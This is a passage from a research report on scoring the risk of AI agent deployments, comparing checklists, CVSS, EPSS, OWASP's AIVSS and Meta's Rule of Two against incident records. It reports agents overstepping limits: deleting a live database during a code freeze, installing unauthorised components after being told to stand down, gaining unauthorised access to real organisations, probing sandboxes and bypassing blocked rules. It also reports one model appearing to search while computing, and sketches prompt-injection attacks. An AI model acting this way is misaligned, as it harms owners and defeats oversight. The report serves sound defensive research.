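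EPSS and CVSS differ in purpose and data as well as weighting, so EPSS's large lead doesn't show that complex weighting is eight times as efficient as simple weighting. CVSS was designed to measure severity, and a very severe flaw may be of little use to attackers. EPSS also has much better information about attacks, including published exploit code. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also lists activity recorded by sensors and decoy systems among its inputs. Predicting attacks is much easier with evidence that attackers are already using a flaw than with only a description of it.

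Earlier updates to EPSS also changed the method and the information together, so their effects can't be separated. *SecScore* (2024) reports that EPSS's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from .299 in version 1 to .728 in version 3. Over the same period, the developers replaced the regression with boosted trees, added new sources of data and increased the number of inputs from 16 to 1,477. These figures don't show how well a simple tally of the best new inputs would have done.

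### Approval boards

Some companies use a change approval board, a committee that reviews proposed changes before release. DORA, a research group that surveys software teams, has studied whether such approval helps. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team released software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes still failed about as often as other teams' changes.

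These results come from survey answers, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. They also concern whether approval reduces failures, not whether board members can predict which changes will fail. Board members who read only a short description of a change probably have no more advantage over a tally than a reviewer who reads only a form about an agent.

### When simple scores held up

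Experts set the weights for ING's rules, Scorecard and CVSS. All three predicted failures or attacks weakly, and better Scorecard totals went with worse outcomes in the 2022 study. The simple methods that did well, Meta's regression and the four-question trees, were both fitted to data on past failures. This fits the AgentScore results, in which testing the items mattered much more than weighting them unequally.

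Complex models succeeded most convincingly where there were data on many failures. ING's training data included roughly 2,900 harmful changes, Meta's included 1,981, and EPSS's developers observe about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. But the models that outperformed simple scores also had information those scores lacked, and none of these studies compared an equally weighted tally with a complex model using the same items. The studies therefore don't show how much accuracy a company would lose by giving well-chosen items equal weight.

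A tally could use some of the same information, since Meta's regression includes yes/no inputs such as whether a file has a history of severe faults. An agent checklist could include an item on whether the same team or tool has been involved in an incident before, which may be more informative than another item about policy.

### How agents differ from software changes

The most obvious difference between software changes and agent deployments is the amount of data. If 5% of agent deployments caused incidents, a company would need about 58,000 deployments to collect as many incidents as ING used to train its models. Even a large bank is unlikely to have that many deployments, though it can easily make that many software changes in a few months.

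A faulty software change often causes trouble soon after release, and engineers can usually trace the problem to the change and restore the earlier version. But an agent may work well for months and then fail on an unusual email. Its behaviour can also change without its owner doing anything, if a supplier updates the underlying model or an attacker finds a new way to manipulate it. And restoring an earlier version of the refund agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

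In this respect agents are more like vulnerabilities, whose risk changes as attackers learn. EPSS updates its scores every day, but a checklist completed at launch stays the same until somebody fills it in again. The retailer should at least repeat the review when it gives the refund agent a new tool, raises its payment limit or switches to another model.

Scoring each of these changes, as well as the original launch, would also produce more data. If the retailer changed its agent 50 times a year, it would have 50 scores to compare with what happened next. These would be less informative than scores for 50 separate agents, because they would all involve the same customers, staff and payment system.

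## Count rules now used to review agents

Security groups, technology companies and governments have published several rules for scoring AI agents, and most involve counting or adding up answers. The rules differ in what they count and in whether one bad answer can decide the result. No published study appears to have checked any of them against later agent incidents.

### OWASP's score for agent vulnerabilities

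The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, is the most detailed of these rules. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score, the 0-to-10 severity rating that did poorly at predicting attacks, and raises it according to how much the agent can do.

An assessor scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

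- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- poor traceability
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

On the first factor, for example, an agent gets 0 if a person always approves its actions, 0.5 if it acts alone only in test or non-critical settings, and 1 if it acts alone in live systems. The assessor adds up the ten scores and calculates:

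uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The table uses the default multiplier of 0.97, and all but its last column use a mitigation factor of 1.

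| CVSS score | Factor sum 0 | Factor sum 5 | Factor sum 10 | Factor sum 10, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

The factors only fill the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so they add the most to flaws that would otherwise be minor. All ten together can add 1.3 points to a flaw rated 8.7, but 5.8 points to one rated 4.0. Once an agent's factor sum reaches 7.5, any unmitigated flaw scores at least 7.0, which OWASP classes as High. This effect is partly deliberate. OWASP advises companies to respond to a large increase by restricting the agent, because patching the flaw would leave most of the score in place.

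High factor sums also narrow the range of scores. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity bands from Low to Critical. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. Some clustering is expected because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but similar results would give a security team little help in deciding what to fix first. Poor traceability scores a full point in every example, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

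For severe flaws, the single judgement about mitigation outweighs all ten factors. A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which is Medium, and one with partial mitigation cannot be Critical. OWASP says the framework's designers set the 0.67 floor by agreement. It calls the floor a "provisional anchor" and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their defences work.

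Suppose the refund agent has a prompt-injection flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. If the careless version has a factor sum of 5 and the careful version 3, they score 7.9 and 7.2, both rated High. The careful version drops to 4.8 only if the assessor also credits it with strong mitigation. Human approval could then count twice, because it lowers the autonomy factor and is also credited as a defence.

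AIVSS scores each vulnerability in a deployment, whereas the tally in this report scores the whole deployment. An agent with ten known flaws gets ten scores, and OWASP warns against averaging them because a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. It recommends that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to rate the whole system High, Moderate or Low. If an agent confidently misreads the returns policy, AIVSS might not cover the error at all, since a misreading has no obvious CVSS score.

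OWASP describes a December 2025 survey of its contributors as an external validation signal. The contributors ranked ten types of agent risk by severity, so the survey measured the opinions of people already involved in the project and can't show whether higher scores go with more incidents. Those opinions also weren't entirely consistent with OWASP's main list, which is ranked by expert-assessed severity. The list puts cascading failures third, but the survey's respondents placed them near the bottom.

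### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other rules are based on one dangerous combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against the one already described: access to private data, exposure to outsiders' content and a way to send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions inside an email or web page. An attacker could therefore email an assistant instructions to forward password-reset messages and delete the originals.

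Willison lists 17 cases in which products such as Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot were open to this attack. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out, which supports the idea that removing one feature is enough to stop the attack. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations rather than real incidents. Like OWASP's incident records, the list also leaves out agents that had no incidents, so it can't show how much the combination raises the risk.

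Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting records and making payments as well as sending data out.

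Developers can choose which property to give up. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send replies only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

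The refund agent always has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it may not pay refunds without supervision. Only the careful version passes, because an employee approves each payment. But it would still pass if the employee saw the amount of a refund but not the bank account, which is the flaw described earlier. Meta acknowledges that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

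In OWASP's AIVSS, an incomplete defence lowers the score by 17%, whereas Willison gives no credit for a filter that catches 95% of attacks, because attackers can reword their instructions endlessly. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 50 different emails would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

### Weighted questions and the weakest area

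Canada requires federal departments to complete a much longer questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The weights are unequal. Questions about data and the system's impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, while those about the algorithm account for only 15.

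The total falls into one of four levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The risk score drops by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. A project with 95 risk points is at 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its risk score to about 81 and moves it to Level II. One more point for paperwork could therefore reduce the oversight a system gets.

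Another weakness is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a team that knows little about its system can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

The questionnaire measures how much a system could affect people and was not designed to forecast failures. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials who run it call it a work in progress. Departments must publish their final results. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the tool, gives a system 30 risk points and Level I, with no peer review required. Researchers could test whether the scores predict failures by following such systems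 for several years and comparing their scores with any recorded failures.

Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published the ML Test Score in 2017, before companies were deploying agents widely, to measure a machine-learning system's readiness for production. A team earned half a point for each of 28 tests it ran by hand and a full point for each it automated. It added up its points separately for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring, and the lowest of the four totals was its final score. Strength in one area therefore couldn't make up for weakness in another, and a team with perfect marks in three areas but no points for monitoring scored zero.

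Consultants use red-flag lists with simpler cut-offs, typically advising a company to pause a project once it has a set number of warning signs. Few of these cut-offs have published validation, so a threshold of three or five may be a guess.

### When equal counts hide different risks

The careful refund agent scores three because it meets all three conditions for Willison's attack. Another agent at the same retailer drafts product descriptions from the company's own catalogue, and staff approve each one before it goes online. It also scores three, because nobody has tested it on its real work, no specific person is assigned to watch it, and it has no tested way to undo its actions. A criminal can try to steal from the retailer by emailing the first agent but has no obvious way to attack the second. The second is more likely to make mistakes that nobody notices, though a poor product description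 seldom does much harm.

Missing safeguards matter more when an agent has more power, so the effects of the two don't simply add. A company that can't undo an agent's actions has little to worry about if the agent only writes drafts, but much more if it moves money.

A *veto* is a rule that flags a deployment for one feature or combination of features, regardless of the other checklist answers. The retailer could use a veto like Meta's to flag any agent that has all three attack conditions and acts without approval. It could also keep the tally and add a ninth item, worth one point, for the same combination. The table compares these options for five invented deployments, using a tally threshold of five.

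| Deployment | Plain tally | Veto | Tally with ninth item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful refund agent | 3, pass | Pass | 3, pass |
| Catalogue writer | 3, pass | Pass | 3, pass |
| Refund agent that is careful except for paying without approval | 4, pass | Flag | 5, flag |
| Internal agent that repairs stock records, with no safeguards | 5, flag | Pass | 5, flag |
| Careless refund agent | 8, flag | Flag | 9, flag |

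The plain tally misses the third deployment, where good testing and monitoring offset the lack of approval. The veto misses the fourth, which could destroy live records without an attacker. The nine-item tally flags both. At this threshold, the ninth item works as a veto because any deployment that meets it already has four points from the items it combines. It would lose this effect at a threshold of six, so a company that changes its threshold should check how the change affects its combination items.

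A plain tally still detects combinations reasonably well, because a deployment with all three attack conditions starts with three points. Suppose each of the eight items is present in half of all deployments, independently of the others. A deployment with all three conditions then scores higher than one missing at least one of them about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. At a threshold of five, the tally flags 81% of deployments with the combination and 30% of the rest. A veto on the combination would flag every deployment that has it and no others, but it would ignore every other kind of risk.

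Adding a combination item also creates more work. Under the trade-off assumed earlier for reviewers' overrides, an extra flag is worthwhile if more than one in 20 such flags is correct. Only 2.6% of the deployments that the plain tally passed had an incident, so those with the combination would need to have roughly twice that risk. Willison's explanation makes this plausible, but OWASP's records contain few prompt-injection cases, which is a reason to check.

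### Whether reviewers give the same answers

All of these rules assume that different reviewers would answer the questions the same way. The best evidence on this comes from CVSS. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% said that it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% said network and 60% said local. At those rates, two randomly chosen users would agree only 58% of the time about the Chrome flaw and 52% about the Acrobat flaw.

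When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave a different severity. If this means they changed at least one of their four ratings, and each rating was equally likely to change, about a quarter of the individual ratings changed.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had described as troublesome, so typical agreement on CVSS is probably higher. They also tested version 3.1, whereas AIVSS requires version 4.0, which replaced one of the most disputed questions. They explain the disagreement by noting that correct answers depended more on the questions than on how experienced the users were. Clearer checklist questions may therefore help more than senior reviewers, provided that people read the definitions. In this study, 30% of the users had never read the CVSS documentation.

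Reviewers of AI agents and other AI systems have agreed more often, although the tests are small. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's protocol for agents that make payments. Eight experts assigned AIVSS severity bands to threats against the protocol, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the researchers' own. The study appears to have used an earlier version of AIVSS, since one of the study's factors, goal-driven planning, isn't in version 0.8.

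This result may look better than it is because severity bands are wide. Only 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached the High band, so experts who chose Medium or Low by default could often have been right by luck. Researchers usually correct for lucky matches with a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of 55 papers on evaluating AI systems, for this reason classes studies that report only percentage agreement as incomplete.

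*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) does report kappa. Two assessors rated the strength of security controls in 30 cases on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave identical ratings in 18 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences. Some of this disagreement would not show up on a yes/no item. If the differences were spread evenly over the scale and it were split at any one point into "adequate" and "inadequate", the assessors would disagree in about four of the 30 cases.

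The assessors disagreed mostly about safeguards that were described in a document but not enforced. Reviewers using the refund checklist could disagree in the same way. One might count a written plan for reversing mistaken refunds as a tested way to undo them, while another might want proof that staff had tried the plan.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, also suggests that reviewers differ more over evidence than over how to judge it. Different panels rated 22 agents using separately compiled dossiers. When both panels rated a capability, their ratings matched exactly 84% of the time and were almost never more than one level apart. But more than half of their differences arose because one panel rated a capability that the other decided it couldn't assess. When new panels used the same dossier, they reached the same overall level in all eight repeat ratings, and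 in 27 of 30 comparisons in a separate rerun.

When the panels used separate dossiers, they agreed on the overall level for only 11 of the 22 agents, even though their individual ratings were close. The pass/fail gates in *AgentStripes* probably contributed, because a small difference on one decisive question can change the whole result. Vetoes have the same drawback. If a reviewer wrongly records that someone approves each refund, the tally falls by only one point, but a veto triggered by missing approval no longer applies. Companies should therefore base vetoes on facts they can check, such as permission settings.

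Small disagreements between reviewers can also change which agents get a deeper review. If two reviewers agree on each of the eight items 90% of the time, independently of the other items, they will differ on at least one item in 57% of deployments. The earlier calculation with inconsistent reviewers showed that this does little harm to the overall ranking, but it can move an agent with a tally near the threshold from one side to the other.

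OWASP's worked examples don't follow its scoring guide consistently. Under the guide, an agent gets a full point for self-modification only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or generate or run code. One example gives an online assistant that full point because an attacker gradually changes its goals through conversation. A stricter reviewer might give half a point, which would lower the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from High to Medium. In another example, several factors seem to describe the attacker's deepfake tool rather than the company's agent.

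A company can't measure how well its reviewers agree unless it keeps each reviewer's answers. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) rates products for building agents on nine equally weighted dimensions, but the researchers didn't keep the individual scores, so they couldn't calculate agreement between raters. They also warn that when ratings on very different dimensions closely match, a general impression of the product may have influenced them all. Such shared errors don't cancel out when the ratings are added up.

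The retailer could make its own list more consistent by asking for evidence that two reviewers would both recognise. For example, it could ask for the date staff last reversed a test refund, rather than whether the refund agent has a tested way to undo its actions. If nobody can supply a date, the item scores 1, which is the opposite of Canada's rule for unknown risks. The team can then remove the point by running the test.

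## What records of agent failures say about which items matter

Clear questions help two reviewers give the same answers, but they don't make those answers informative. An item belongs on the refund agent's checklist only if deployments that score on it go on to have more incidents than those that don't. The best way to find out is to score many deployments at launch and then track their incidents. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a study for AI agents. Researchers have tracked agents over time in narrower ways and collected hundreds of failure reports. These reports show how agents cause harm, but they are much less useful for predicting which deployments will cause it.

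### Studies that follow agents forward

The closest design is in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* by two public health researchers, Jiang and Colditz (2026). They borrowed the cohort study from medicine, where researchers follow a defined group of people and record who falls ill. They gave 200 agents, built on nine language models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated workplace and logged every action. In 23% of the tasks, an agent opened a file in its own folder that it didn't need. In 18%, an agent went outside the folder or tried something that the environment blocked, which they call probing. Agents that had opened an unneeded file during a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). The odds are the chance that an agent probes divided by the chance that it doesn't.

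All 200 agents had the same tools and working environment, so the study couldn't test the checklist's items. The probing also took place in a sandbox. In a second cohort of 106 agents, when two agents on the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. A checklist would give both agents the same score, so part of the difference between success and failure is luck that no checklist can predict. Agents in this cohort also examined the data before choosing a method in 83% of their first ten tasks but only 68% of their last ten, so a short trial could make an agent look more careful than it will be in regular use.

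In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had new models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the results with what the models did after release. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. It also underestimated how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

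These predictions are about a model, not a deployment, and the main data exclude business accounts and coding agents. The method is also poor at finding rare failures, because a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one that happens once in 10 million.

The digital bank Nubank ran a test much closer to the refund agent. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated customers talking to four versions of a customer-service agent and compared the results with 1,000 real conversations for each version. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. Its failure scores correlated .74 with the real ones, but with only four versions, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. The scores measured service quality, and the simulator replaced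 any tool that could change real records with an imitation, so the test couldn't show what damage the agent might do. Nubank was also reporting on its own product, and two of the researchers work for the firm that makes the simulator.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The largest collection specific to agents is the Agent Incident Registry, the source of the Replit and Copilot examples at the start. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicate reports, which produced 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those (24%) harmed someone.

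The share of records with harm rises with the agent's autonomy. It is 8% both for assistants that respond to a user's requests and for agents that need approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures appear to strongly support the item on acting without approval. The table divides the same 336 records by how each event came to light. *Events in use* are real-world attacks and failures that involved no attacker. *Researchers' findings* are reported security flaws and demonstrations.

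| Autonomy | Events in use that caused harm | Researchers' findings that caused harm | Share with harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
| Approval needed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

Researchers' findings almost never involve harm. They make up 92% of the records for assistants and for agents that need approval, but only 44% of the records for fully autonomous agents. At every level of autonomy, most events in use caused harm. The rise from 8% to 54% therefore comes largely from where researchers looked for flaws.

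Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every autonomy group had the same mix of sources. Across the full catalogue, which also includes robots and other non-generative systems, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The same adjustment for the 336 records gives about 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. The 32% would fall to 26% if the two harmful findings from researchers had been harmless.

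This doesn't show that autonomy is safe either. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, more of their records will be events in use, and adjusting for how each event came to light will remove much of that real difference. In this registry, how an event came to light matches whether it caused harm in all but 28 of 487 records, so the data can't separate the two.

The overall share of 24% also depends on one research website, which supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them harmful. Without that website, the share rises to 31%. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected. They also judged autonomy from what the agent did during the event, whereas a reviewer has to judge it from the settings before launch.

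The registry is more useful for showing what kinds of harm a checklist should cover. Of the 81 harmful events, 44 were real-world attacks and 34 involved no attacker. A reviewer who looked only for the dangerous combination Willison describes could miss much of the harm that involves no attacker.

### What a list of failures cannot show

The registry has no deployments that ran without trouble, which is its most important gap for testing checklist items. It also lacks much of the information about the failures. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish what access the agent's tools had in any of the 487 cases. For 390 cases, their sources gave no information about how the controls performed, and few sources made clear whether the agent's actions could be reversed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public reports leave out sensitive material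 such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. They recommend giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools.

Better records of failures would still not be enough to show which checklist items matter. Suppose that 40 of the 50 failing deployments in the earlier example of 1,000 acted without approval. Whether this helps predict failure depends on how many of the 950 sound deployments also acted without approval.

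| Sound deployments that also act without approval | Incident rate without approval | Incident rate with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 380 (40%) | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 760 (80%) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 855 (90%) | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The same 50 failures could mean that acting without approval greatly raises the risk of failure, makes no difference, or goes with a lower risk. OWASP's incident corpus also has this problem.

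Researchers wouldn't have to score all 950 sound deployments to find out. In a *case-control study*, they would compare each failing deployment with a few similar ones that were still running safely when the incident happened. With four for each failure, they would score 50 failing deployments and 200 sound ones. If 40% of the sound ones act without approval, the comparison is:

odds ratio = (40 / 10) / (80 / 120) = 6

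Scoring all 1,000 deployments would give the same odds ratio. The odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the incident rates (9.5% to 1.7%, or about 5.5) because incidents are rare here.

The refund agent might be matched with other agents that launched in the same quarter, handle a similar number of customers and do similar work. Companies watch their most dangerous agents most closely, and matching would help with this problem by comparing agents that could do similar damage. Researchers shouldn't match on an item they want to test, because the failing and sound deployments would then have the same answer to it. They should also score every deployment from documents written before launch, without knowing which ones failed, because a scorer who knows that an agent deleted a database will probably look harder for missing safeguards.

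A study like this could show which items predict incidents, but researchers couldn't use it to convert a tally into a probability of an incident unless they also knew how many deployments their sample came from. Finding deployments without incidents would be the hardest part, because companies rarely publish anything about them.

### Three failures scored against the checklist

Individual cases can show whether a reviewer could have answered a checklist item correctly, but they can't validate the item. The three cases below are unusually serious or well documented.

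The Replit agent reportedly deleted the live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Kumar and colleagues, the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent could run consequential commands without approval for each one, and the freeze evidently didn't block changes to the database.

In the second case, at a university research lab, an agent recommended installing a software tool immediately and was told to stand down (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026, *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*). Six hours later, the lab's head forwarded it a social media thread about the tool for discussion, then said "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent took this as approval. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten the list of its original skills and attempted a command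 that required administrator rights.

Cuadros and Maiga trace the failure to several conditions. The agent had almost unrestricted access to the computer, it had instructions both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and no software enforced the order to stand down. They can't say how much the forwarded thread contributed. Cuadros built and ran the system, so he was investigating his own lab.

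The third case involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises, and neither Anthropic nor the firm knew. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

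The table shows each case's score on the eight items, with a question mark where the answer is unclear from the published accounts. The exercises appear twice because Anthropic's staff would have scored them very differently before and after discovering the open connection.

| Item | Replit | University lab | Anthropic, as believed | Anthropic, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval of each action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
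| Can change or delete live data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads content written by outsiders | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Can see private data | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
| Can send data or money out | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no tested way to undo its actions | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
| Has no named person watching it | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| Nobody has tested it on its real tasks | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Possible tally | 2–8 | 4–7 | 1–3 | 6–8 |

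The Replit deployment could have scored anything from two to eight, so we can't tell whether a threshold of five would have flagged it. The lab's agent would probably have reached five, but many research agents that never caused trouble might have reached it too.

Anthropic's exercises are the most worrying case for a tally. With a threshold of five, the reviewer would have passed a deployment that should have been flagged, regardless of how the two uncertain items were scored. An extra item asking whether the agent was isolated from the internet wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer would have answered it wrongly too. One false belief changed five answers in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel out.

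Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the exercises, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A better checklist item would therefore be "When did somebody last try to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment and fail?"

The open connection was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that its models also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The refund agent is much less likely to behave this way, because these models ran without their usual security safeguards and had been told to attack.

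The investigation is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. But to evaluate a checklist item on isolation, we would also need to know how many of the other runs had an open connection.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave agents internet access on purpose. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. Reviewers would have scored a checklist item on isolation correctly, but all 122 runs would have received the same score, so the item could not have distinguished those 10 runs from the rest.

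### Controls that people misunderstood

Reviewers of ordinary coding agents can make the same kind of mistake Anthropic made. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) searched public bug reports about three coding agents and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent or its controls didn't behave as the user expected. In 17, a control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or how it worked. In three, the control failed even though the user understood it correctly.

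One of those three users had written rules to stop an agent from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The program listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. A reviewer who checked the settings page would have recorded a working safeguard. Yan chose well-documented episodes and classified them alone, so the counts don't show how common such problems are.

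*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of damage by coding agents. It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 158 are confirmed incidents and the rest are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

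Prompt injections played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports, while agents took a wrong action in 130. Safeguards failed in 147, often because an agent found another way to do something a rule had blocked. Zhong and colleagues also warn that frequent requests for approval wear users down until they approve everything or turn the requests off. An agent can therefore ask for approval of each action and still act without a real check.

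To test recovery, they also built a file system that shows an agent the effects of its commands, lets it undo them, and holds its changes until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This is direct evidence that a working undo can prevent loss, although the researchers tested their own system on a small set of tasks.

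### Surveys of agents in use

A survey of working agents could supply examples of sound deployments, which incident collections lack. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is an academic study based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. It concludes that teams make agents reliable mainly through how they design the whole system, not through better algorithms. This supports a checklist that scores tools, permissions and oversight together instead of only the model. But the study describes how teams build agents and doesn't compare agents that later had incidents with agents that didn't.

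Companies' own figures are more detailed but cover fewer agents. Nubank reports that, in a live trial, an agent it had improved using simulated customers resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human help than its predecessor. This supports testing before launch as a way to improve service, but it doesn't show that tested agents cause fewer losses. The comparison is also imperfect because the new agent handled a broader range of requests.

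Outsiders can't easily fill the gap from published documents. Cuadros and Maiga cite a 2025 index of 30 commercial agents, 25 of which had no public description of their safety. To match failing deployments with sound ones, a researcher would need access to companies' internal reviews.

### The evidence for each item

The ratings below are judgements based on all of these records. *Fair* means the item accounts for a large share of recorded harm or has some support from an experiment. *Weak* means real cases support the item but comparisons are missing or conflict. No item is rated *strong*, because that would require a comparison with sound deployments, which no item has.

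| Item | Main support | Main problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval of each action | True in all three cases | The registry's trend depends on where researchers looked, and people may approve without checking | Weak |
| Can change or delete live data | Writing and deleting make up 83% of the recorded file misuse | Most coding agents need this permission, so it may not distinguish them | Fair |
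| Reads content written by outsiders | Attackers can use it to redirect an agent | 34 of the registry's 81 harmful events had no attacker | Weak |
| Can see private data | Leaked secrets make up 17% of the recorded file misuse | The registry has no data on tool access | Weak |
| Can send data or money out | Leaks and mistaken payments require it | The registry has too little data on financial losses | Weak |
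| Has no tested way to undo its actions | Much of the recorded harm was permanent, and an undo system worked in tests | Nobody has compared real deployments with and without one | Fair |
| Has no named person watching it | The lab's head stopped the agent after twelve minutes | People often notice harm too late, and watched agents may have more reported incidents | Weak |
| Nobody has tested it on its real tasks | Simulations can predict some common failures | Tests missed rare and severe ones | Weak |

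An item with a weak rating may still matter a lot, because the ratings reflect how much is known about each item. Sending money out is probably one of the refund agent's greatest dangers, but the largest study of damage covers only coding agents and their files. The ratings therefore don't justify giving recovery twice the weight of payments.

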